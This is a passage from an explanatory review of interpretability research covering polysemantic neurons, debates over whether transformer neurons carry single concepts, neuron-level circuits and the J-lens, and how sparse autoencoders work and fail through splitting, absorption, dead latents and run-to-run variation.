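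A shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference, because the trained network had the same architecture as the evolved one. A shortage should also discourage fracture, since duplicates use up neurons. A rotated code is an unlikely explanation too. When Kumar and colleagues rotated the trained network's activations to line up with their main directions of variation, the patterns became only slightly tidier. Changing weights in random directions still distorted the trained network's picture, but produced meaningful changes in the evolved network's picture.

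In "Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning", Kumar et al. suspect that the order of learning affects how entangled a network's representations become. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull became symmetric long before they looked like skulls, and later generations built on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was instead fitted directly to the finished picture. Evolution alone does not seem to be enough to produce the cleaner structure, because an earlier experiment that used the same kind of algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets produced networks with many more neurons and connections.

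Gradient descent can do better under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in their layer and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its remaining patterns more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect when they reduced the network to the same size. The best number of layers differed for each picture. Do and colleagues measured success by the share of weights they could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognized the object. A weight that does almost nothing would also pass this test, so the score partly measures robustness.

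Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and trained the first network to produce activations that were easy to reconstruct. This made the neurons of a butterfly network visibly more regular. It also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the usual steps, though learning speed is only indirect evidence of cleaner concepts.

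It is much less clear that large models have fractured entangled representations. Each of Kumar and colleagues' networks learned a single picture, and they acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might represent symmetry only once, and that other architectures, such as transformers, may behave differently. The target pictures also came from the evolved networks, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, which may not be true for photographs and text.

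Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models concerns behavior. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. An OpenAI image generator from March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They infer from these failures that the models use separate mechanisms for what should be a single task. But one shared mechanism could also fail in this way if it received less accurate information about the less familiar case. Studies of models' internal workings are better evidence. One found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules about particular squares, which supports fracture more than entanglement.

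Kumar and colleagues also suggest that fractured and entangled circuitry likely causes superposition and polysemantic neurons. The toy models in the previous section are evidence against this as a general explanation, because superposition was the best available solution in those models regardless of how training proceeded.

### Overlaps that recur across models

If mixing came only from chance, separately trained models should mix different concepts. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for mixtures shared by two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of latents with overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions. Steering along one latent's direction made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect was stronger when the overlap was larger.

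They then tested whether these pairs also mattered in larger models by putting snippets of text that strongly activated one latent of a pair in front of a prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this brought words of the other latent's type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens.

| Target words | Model | Strong overlap in small models | Weak overlap | Random snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
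| Locations | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Locations | Gemma 2 9B | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Locations | Llama 3.1 70B | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Science | Gemma 2 9B | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Science | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

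Strong overlap did better than random snippets in every row, but never by more than six percentage points, and weak overlap did slightly better than strong overlap in two rows. Several other types of words showed no clear transfer. Steering the larger models' activations with vectors derived from the same kind of text worked much better, with success rates above 95% for locations, names and emotions. However, the effect of such vectors in the small models hardly depended on the amount of overlap, so the high success rates are poor evidence that overlap was responsible.

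Gong and colleagues also asked two language models to look for hidden connections in 459,229 overlapping pairs that the small models shared. At least one found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of the pairs. Some connections may be easy to miss; both language models rejected a link between Beethoven and frustration, which the researchers thought might reflect his deafness. In a separate test, a language model had to choose the more related of two pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

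Gong and colleagues argue that these results challenge the view of polysemanticity as an accident of training. The results are evidence against chance as the only cause, but they do not show that incidental polysemanticity is rare. The number of shared pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many would match by chance, since a single autoencoder with 32,768 latents has more than 500 million pairs. Some overlaps may also come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Correlations in the training data could explain the rest, if concepts occur together in ways that are not clear from their short descriptions. Researchers could test this by training copies of a small model from different random weights, some on the same text and some on different text. If correlations are responsible, copies trained on the same text should share more pairs.

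## Do single neurons carry single concepts after all?

All of these explanations assume that many neurons really are mixed. The best-known evidence for that came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who presented that evidence, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others misread the classic examples and that most neurons in modern models are readable as they are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Several studies from 2026 support parts of it, and others dispute it.

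### Why researchers gave up on neurons

One InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" in an unlikely combination of dog neurons and later layers could recover it.

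Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, described polysemantic neurons as "especially severe" in these models and as a major obstacle to understanding MLP blocks. In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Cammarata tried to automate describing neurons. A language model read excerpts that activated a neuron and wrote a short description. In a second run, the model was given only the description and guessed the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description scored well if the guesses correlated with the real activations. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about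 it.

A low score can mean that the neuron is mixed or that the description is bad. Cammarata gives the example of a newer tool that listed several unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. The neuron was often active just before the word "boat", but the tool missed this because it used only the text that came earlier.

### A second look at the image models

To find out what an image neuron responds to, researchers often start with noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron is as active as possible. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the adjusted pictures picked up whiskers and fur that were not needed to activate the neuron, according to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay. Cammarata's team kept the adjustment closer to the way real photographs activate the network and looked at what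 suppressed the neuron most. They interpret 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a flame and the water jets of a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The dog neurons have a similar explanation. They detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, such as many dogs in photographs and a car seen from the front. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to encode the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

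If these readings are right, the two classic examples are not evidence of superposition. That does not show that superposition is absent, so Cammarata also tried to force it. He cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons, this one should have done so. 雷峰网 reports that each of the ten neurons instead covered a broader concept. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

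This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because curves appear in almost every photograph. Elhage and colleagues' toy models did not use superposition for features that were often active, and they sometimes merged features that always occurred together. A layer full of rare, unrelated features would be a harder test.

Comparing architectures gives stronger evidence. Cammarata and Olah found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, Cammarata judges 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, improving the architecture at the same size should not have fixed the problem. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one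 has neurons for many specific kinds.

Older networks may be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than the neurons did. This counts against the view that neurons are always the right unit, but it is consistent with Cammarata's claim that better architectures have cleaner neurons.

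### One main job

The language-model part of the essay counts neuron poles rather than neurons. In most recent language models, a neuron computes its activation from two dot products, *g* and *u*, of the stream with two input vectors:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, close to *g* when *g* is large and positive and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. When *g* = 3, the activation is 5.7 for *u* = 2 and −5.7 for *u* = −2. When *g* = −3, the same values of *u* give activations of only −0.3 and 0.3. The neuron can therefore add its output vector to the stream or subtract it, and each sign, or pole, may occur on different inputs.

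In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

The offshoots come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from the inputs it already detects to related ones, and from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step in its growth is easy to follow.

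But a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. 雷峰网 describes an image neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Tracking a neuron's responses during training gives much better evidence for such a chain than making one up afterwards, because the tracking could show that the proposed order is wrong. Cammarata did this when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find. A useful control for the audit would be to mix the top texts of two unrelated neurons and see how often the auditors still find one main job.

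Cammarata says the 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditors ignore it. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around him, and the Titanic neuron does so for other voyages and steam engines. The figure also changes depending on whether two similar idioms in different languages count as one thing or two. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He thinks the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron.

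That reasonably answers whether superposition explains the sharing, but it is less useful to someone who wants to read concepts off neurons. If a neuron is active for both "iy" and "do it yourself", an observer can't tell from the neuron which of them the text contains, even knowing exactly how it came to respond to both. 雷峰网 notes that the essay uses "clean" to mean coherently organized, not limited to one thing per neuron.

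*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes two critics with broader objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person could label most of the neurons in a model correctly and still not know how they combine to produce a sentence or a proof.

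### How many neurons a behavior needs

Before the essay appeared, Arora and colleagues had already approached neurons from the other side. They began with a behavior, the subject-verb agreement task described earlier, and asked how few neurons could produce it. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B they multiplied two numbers: how much its activation changes between "the parents" and "the parent", and how strongly a small change in that activation affects the model's preference for "are" over "is". They kept the neurons with the highest scores and held the rest at their averages. To measure success they used

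faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the lead of the correct verb over the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model's lead is 4 points, the circuit's is 3.8 and the lead with nothing is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which the circuit's neurons are held at their averages and the others run normally. A good circuit should then leave almost no lead.

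About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to come close to perfect on both tests, as few as with the latents of sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favored the autoencoders partly because those comparisons used coordinates of the MLP's output instead of neurons, and partly because they estimated each unit's effect with a noisy method. Arora and colleagues replaced that method with RelP, which computes the effects using straight-line approximations of the model's curved functions. On a question that takes two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

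In DCI terms, this is evidence about completeness (how many neurons represent a concept) but not disentanglement (how many concepts a neuron represents). Each of the 200 neurons for verb agreement could also take part in a hundred other behaviors.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, looked at ordinary text instead of one task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. At each token they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 per layer. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. This somewhat supports Cammarata's practice of concentrating on strong activations, at least in this model.

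inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. They held the rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. The same happened, less steeply, in the other three families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token.

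| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the rise may come from the measure, because larger models start with a lower loss and 2.9% of that is a smaller allowance. Still, following everything that a large model does on one token would mean reading 286,000 neurons, even if each had a single function. The results also make the 90% figure less certain, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model. If dense models need a fifth or more of their neurons on each token, an audit of the strongest activations may miss some that matter. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure directly with a labeling study.

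They also question the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

The router may explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends an expert only computer code, the neurons there never receive a poem that might activate them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. They have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Even if sorting explains the selectivity, the neurons are still selective in the running model, since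 they receive only the tokens that the router sends. But we could not then expect neurons in dense models to be as selective.

### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues also tried to replace the question of whether a neuron carries one concept or several with a less subjective one. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier parts of the model caused it and which later parts used it, and grouped activations with similar causes and uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the others'. But some neurons are polysemantic, and a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes.

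AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Three of the tests went as follows:

- **Detection.** A language model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers ran Qwen with these predictions in place of the real values. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
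- **Writing.** Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison. The description "US states" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost perfectly, even though it is wrong about Texas. The writing test shows that a description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, but not that it includes everything that does. Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests, because a description that is too broad produces activations in the wrong places and so repairs less of the damage. It is also more informative than the correlation the OpenAI team used in 2023, because it weights errors by how much they disturb the model. However, the 73% excludes weak activations and is a share of the repairable damage, not of all the damage.

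The results also depend on which texts are used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for when a model does something new, and a description that works on familiar text may fail there. testingthewaters recommends tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behavior, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. If a neuron has a second function that appears only in such texts, none of the figures above would reflect it.

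### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to many things can still affect the residual stream only by adding or subtracting a multiple of its output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) therefore calls it a "context-gated steering vector". In the companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. The neuron looks badly mixed when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect in both cases.

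To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Geva and colleagues had compared output vectors directly with the model's vocabulary, which ignores whatever the later layers do to them. The J-lens includes the later layers' average effect. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement: change the stream slightly at some layer, record how the final activation vector changes, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix *J*, and the token scores for an output vector *v* are

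scores = *U* *J* *v*

where each row of *U* is the stored vector of one token. Suppose that a model has two dimensions, with (1, 0) stored for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John", and that a neuron's output vector is (1, 0). A direct comparison gives "Mary" 1 and "John" 0. But if the later layers typically turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "Mary" 0.2 and "John" 0.9.

*J* is an average, so it can be misleading. Researchers at Anthropic found that some token positions contribute very noisy values to it, and they built an improved lens, J++, that mostly discards them. The lens also describes a vector only in terms of tokens, so it may miss effects that no single word expresses.

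A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This is evidence against the form of superposition in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network, where a shared neuron wrote to two outputs at once and another neuron canceled the unwanted part. If Llama often worked this way, its neurons should often contribute two unrelated concepts together.

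The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because "John" counts as one contribution in each text. Someone who used that neuron to detect talk of password cracking would get false alarms from Bible commentary. Whether a neuron's inputs or its outputs need to be limited to one concept depends on whether one wants to detect the concept or change it.

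Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether an output means the same thing at different depths. In most layers the meaning stayed roughly the same. And they looked at facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually did have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

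### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Specifying where superposition is supposed to occur resolves much of the disagreement. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a typical transformer uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. This claim applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

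Superposition is much more necessary in the residual stream than in the neurons, because the neurons that write to the stream far outnumber its dimensions. Their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron represents a single concept. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than sharing neurons saves.

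Her remaining argument is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If many computations shared each neuron, one would expect more parts than neurons. This is good evidence only if VPD finds nearly all the parts, and rarely used ones are presumably the easiest to miss.

Linsefors and Cammarata contradict the older view on one point. Elhage and colleagues expected language models to have more useful features than neurons, in which case some neurons must represent more than one feature. Anyone who thinks each neuron carries a single concept therefore has to explain which of the expected features should not be counted. A layer may simply compute fewer features than people assumed, as the VPD count suggests. Or many supposed features, such as individual facts and people, may be combinations of more general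 ones, like the red circles and blue squares of the previous section. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts fit this second possibility. On that view, no single neuron stands for a particular fact, but the neurons that together produce it are all readable.

None of this affects the evidence for overlapping directions in the stream, such as those of GPT-2's token vectors. The stream has no neurons of its own, so finding out what it contains at a given layer still requires another method of identifying its directions.

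## Sparse autoencoders: separating concepts without labels

A probe can find a concept's direction only if somebody has thought of the concept and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few of them. If the model stores sparse features in superposition, some of these directions may be the model's own features, including ones nobody thought to look for.

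### How an SAE works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector *x* of each token at one layer. They then train the SAE on these vectors:

1. Each latent *i* computes its activation from *x*, using an encoder vector *e*ᵢ and a bias *b*ᵢ: *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ).
2. The SAE adds up the latents' directions, scaled by their activations, to get a reconstruction: *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *c* is a constant vector.
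3. Training adjusts all these vectors and biases to bring *x̂* close to *x* while keeping most latents at zero.

The original way to keep latents at zero is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the activations. Training minimizes the average of

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser.

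A Top-K SAE has no penalty. It keeps the *K* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero:

*f* = TopK(*Ex* + *b*),  *L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

where the rows of *E* are the encoder vectors.

Suppose activation vectors have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions of length one: "past tense" (1, 0), "plural" (0, 1) and "question" (0.6, 0.8). The table compares three possible codes for *x* = (1.2, 1.6), with λ = 0.1 and no constant vector.

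| Past tense | Plural | Question | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.95 | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 0.1975 |

"Past tense" and "plural" together reconstruct the vector perfectly, and so does "question" alone, but "question" has a smaller penalty. The best code has "question" at slightly less than its true strength, because the L1 penalty shrinks every activation a little. A Top-K SAE avoids this shrinkage. If *K* is 1 and the encoder vectors equal the directions, the three latents get scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the SAE keeps only "question", at its full strength of 2.

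Top-K has the drawback of using the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. Two newer variants let the number vary from token to token. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, setting activations below it to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

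*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic's researchers first tried to train language models without superposition. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common features, which never occur together, each determine the next token. If the neuron is on for one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but can only guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Language-model training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features. Squared error does not have this problem in the same way, which is one reason to separate concepts after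 the language model is trained, using another network that minimizes squared error.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. Its MLP had 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. The median latent scored 12 on the 14-point scale on which the median neuron scored 0. The contrast is large, but one would expect a lot of mixing in a layer with so few neurons for all kinds of text.

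It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, sarcasm and errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery or the pursuit of power. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these latents, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

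Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. However, many latents were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Making the dictionary 32 times as large therefore gave only about 11 times as many working latents. In the earlier study, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Many newer SAEs are trained with an extra loss term to reduce the number of dead latents.

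### Naming a latent

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. Researchers write descriptions of the latents, and test them, with the methods described earlier for neurons.

Templeton and colleagues tested for specificity and influence. To test specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the description matched texts that activated the latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly fits the highlighted words). To test influence, they changed the latent's activation and looked for a matching change in the model's output. The influence test is fairly independent of training, because an SAE of this kind learns only from activation vectors, not from their effect on the output.

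The specificity test shows whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but not how often the latent misses the concept. A latent could score a perfect 3 on every text and still be inactive on half the texts about its concept, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to detect that concept.

### Splitting and absorption

One latent in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which is called splitting. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-latent dictionary had three, one of which responded mainly to the digits.

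The cause is that sparsity favors specific latents. Suppose a model represents a spaniel as a "dog" vector of length 1 plus a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 for what distinguishes spaniels from other dogs. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring shrinkage, an SAE has these options on a text about a spaniel:

| Active latents | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" only | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| "Dog", plus a latent for what is special about spaniels | 0.15 | 0.50 |
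| One "spaniel" latent that includes the "dog" vector | 0.11 | 1.36 |

The ordinary loss is lowest when a single latent covers both the general and the specific part of a concept. If the dictionary has room for a latent for every dog breed, the general "dog" latent may disappear. This is inconvenient for someone who wants to read or change "dog", but they can still collect the breed latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. If only spaniels are common enough to get their own latent, the "dog" latent still activates for every other breed, but not for spaniels. The texts that activate it most strongly are all about dogs, so it passes the specificity test. A latent for deception could likewise miss one common type of deception.

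Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address both problems by changing the loss. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation vector several times, first with only a small group of latents and then with larger and larger groups that contain the earlier ones:

*L* = Σₘ (‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖² + λ*S*ₘ)

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and *S*ₘ is their sparsity penalty. The last column of the table assumes two groups, one with just the "dog" latent and one with all of them. If "dog" is off on spaniels, the small group reconstructs nothing and has an error of 1.25. Keeping "dog" on is now the best option.

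The small groups may also mix some of a specific concept into a general one. If 30% of the texts about dogs are about spaniels, and a group has only one latent for dogs, the best fixed vector for that latent is the "dog" vector plus 0.3 times the "spaniel" vector.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) attribute part of the problem to training SAEs on all kinds of text, because the limited number of latents then go to frequent, generic patterns. They instead trained SAEs only on medical text, which frees latents for medical concepts. This suits someone auditing a medical model, but these SAEs could easily miss whatever the model does outside medicine.

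### Correlated concepts in one latent

A similar leak occurs when a dictionary is too small for the concepts in the data. Suppose it has a latent for rain but none for umbrellas, and 40% of the texts about rain also mention umbrellas. Both concepts have perpendicular directions of length one. If the latent adds only the "rain" direction, the SAE misses the umbrella in 40% of these texts, so the average error is 0.4. If the latent adds "rain" plus 0.4 times "umbrella", the average error falls to

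0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

Mixing umbrellas into the rain latent improves the SAE's reconstruction, but steering with that latent then adds umbrellas as well as rain. Setting *K* below the number of concepts that are usually active together creates the same pressure to mix concepts.

More latents would help here, but they also create more opportunities for splitting and absorption. Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, so researchers can't simply choose the right number of latents.

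### Curved concepts in pieces

SAEs are designed to represent each concept as one direction, so they have difficulty with concepts that lie on a circle or other curve. An SAE could in principle represent the weekdays as a circle using a few latents that together cover its plane. Because activations cannot be negative, reaching every point on a circle around the origin would take at least three latents, with up to two active at a time. If each day has its own latent instead, only one of the seven needs to be active per input. Training for sparsity therefore favors a separate latent for each day, and nothing in the resulting dictionary shows that Monday is next to Tuesday.

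Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent curves and surfaces, using artificial data made from known shapes in 128 dimensions. An SAE with 512 latents represented each shape with a compact group of latents when about four latents were active at once. When fewer were active, the shapes were split among unrelated groups, and when more were active, many latents were redundant at each point and no longer had a clear role. In real language models, they mostly found a mixture, with some latents specific to one part of a curve and others active over much of it.

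Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping latents after training if they are active together more or less often than expected from the rest of the dictionary. This method recovered the original shapes in the artificial data. They also show that grouping latents with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, is not always enough. Bhalla and colleagues admit that grouping is unreliable when latents are only partly selective, and recommend it because they know of nothing better.

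### Lost reconstruction quality

An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation vector. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers sometimes call this remainder dark matter.

Researchers can test how much information an SAE discards by replacing the activations with its reconstruction while the model runs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This is a rough extrapolation from scaling laws, and SAEs have changed since. But the usual way of reporting results can hide a large drop in performance. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the SAE, and 12 if the layer's output is set to zero.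 The SAE then "recovers" (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2.0) = 97% of the performance, although an increase from 2.0 to 2.3 could undo a large part of the model's training.

Top-K and JumpReLU SAEs reduce the error caused by shrinkage, and larger dictionaries reduce the remaining error. When researchers edit a latent, they can also add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This keeps the loss of that part from damaging the model, but doesn't explain what it contains.

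### Different runs and untrained networks

Retraining an SAE often produces different features, though it should produce the same ones if they were the model's own. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the latents matched between runs.

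The other 70% may still be meaningful. If a dictionary can hold only some of a model's features, two runs may find different ones. Bhalla and colleagues add that an SAE can divide a curve into pieces in many equally good ways, so two runs could represent the same circle with different latents. If either explanation is right, groups of latents should agree better between runs than single latents do. Researchers can train several SAEs and trust the latents that recur, but some of these may still be mistakes, because absorption and merging have systematic causes and can recur too.

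In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated tests rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and any particular word is rare, so the input already has the sparse structure that an SAE is designed to find. A latent for the word "dog" in such a network describes the text and isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

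High interpretability scores are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found features the model learned in training. A network with random weights is a useful control. Better evidence comes from latents for abstract concepts such as sarcasm, which do not depend on particular words, and from changes in the model's output when someone edits a latent.

### Tests with known features

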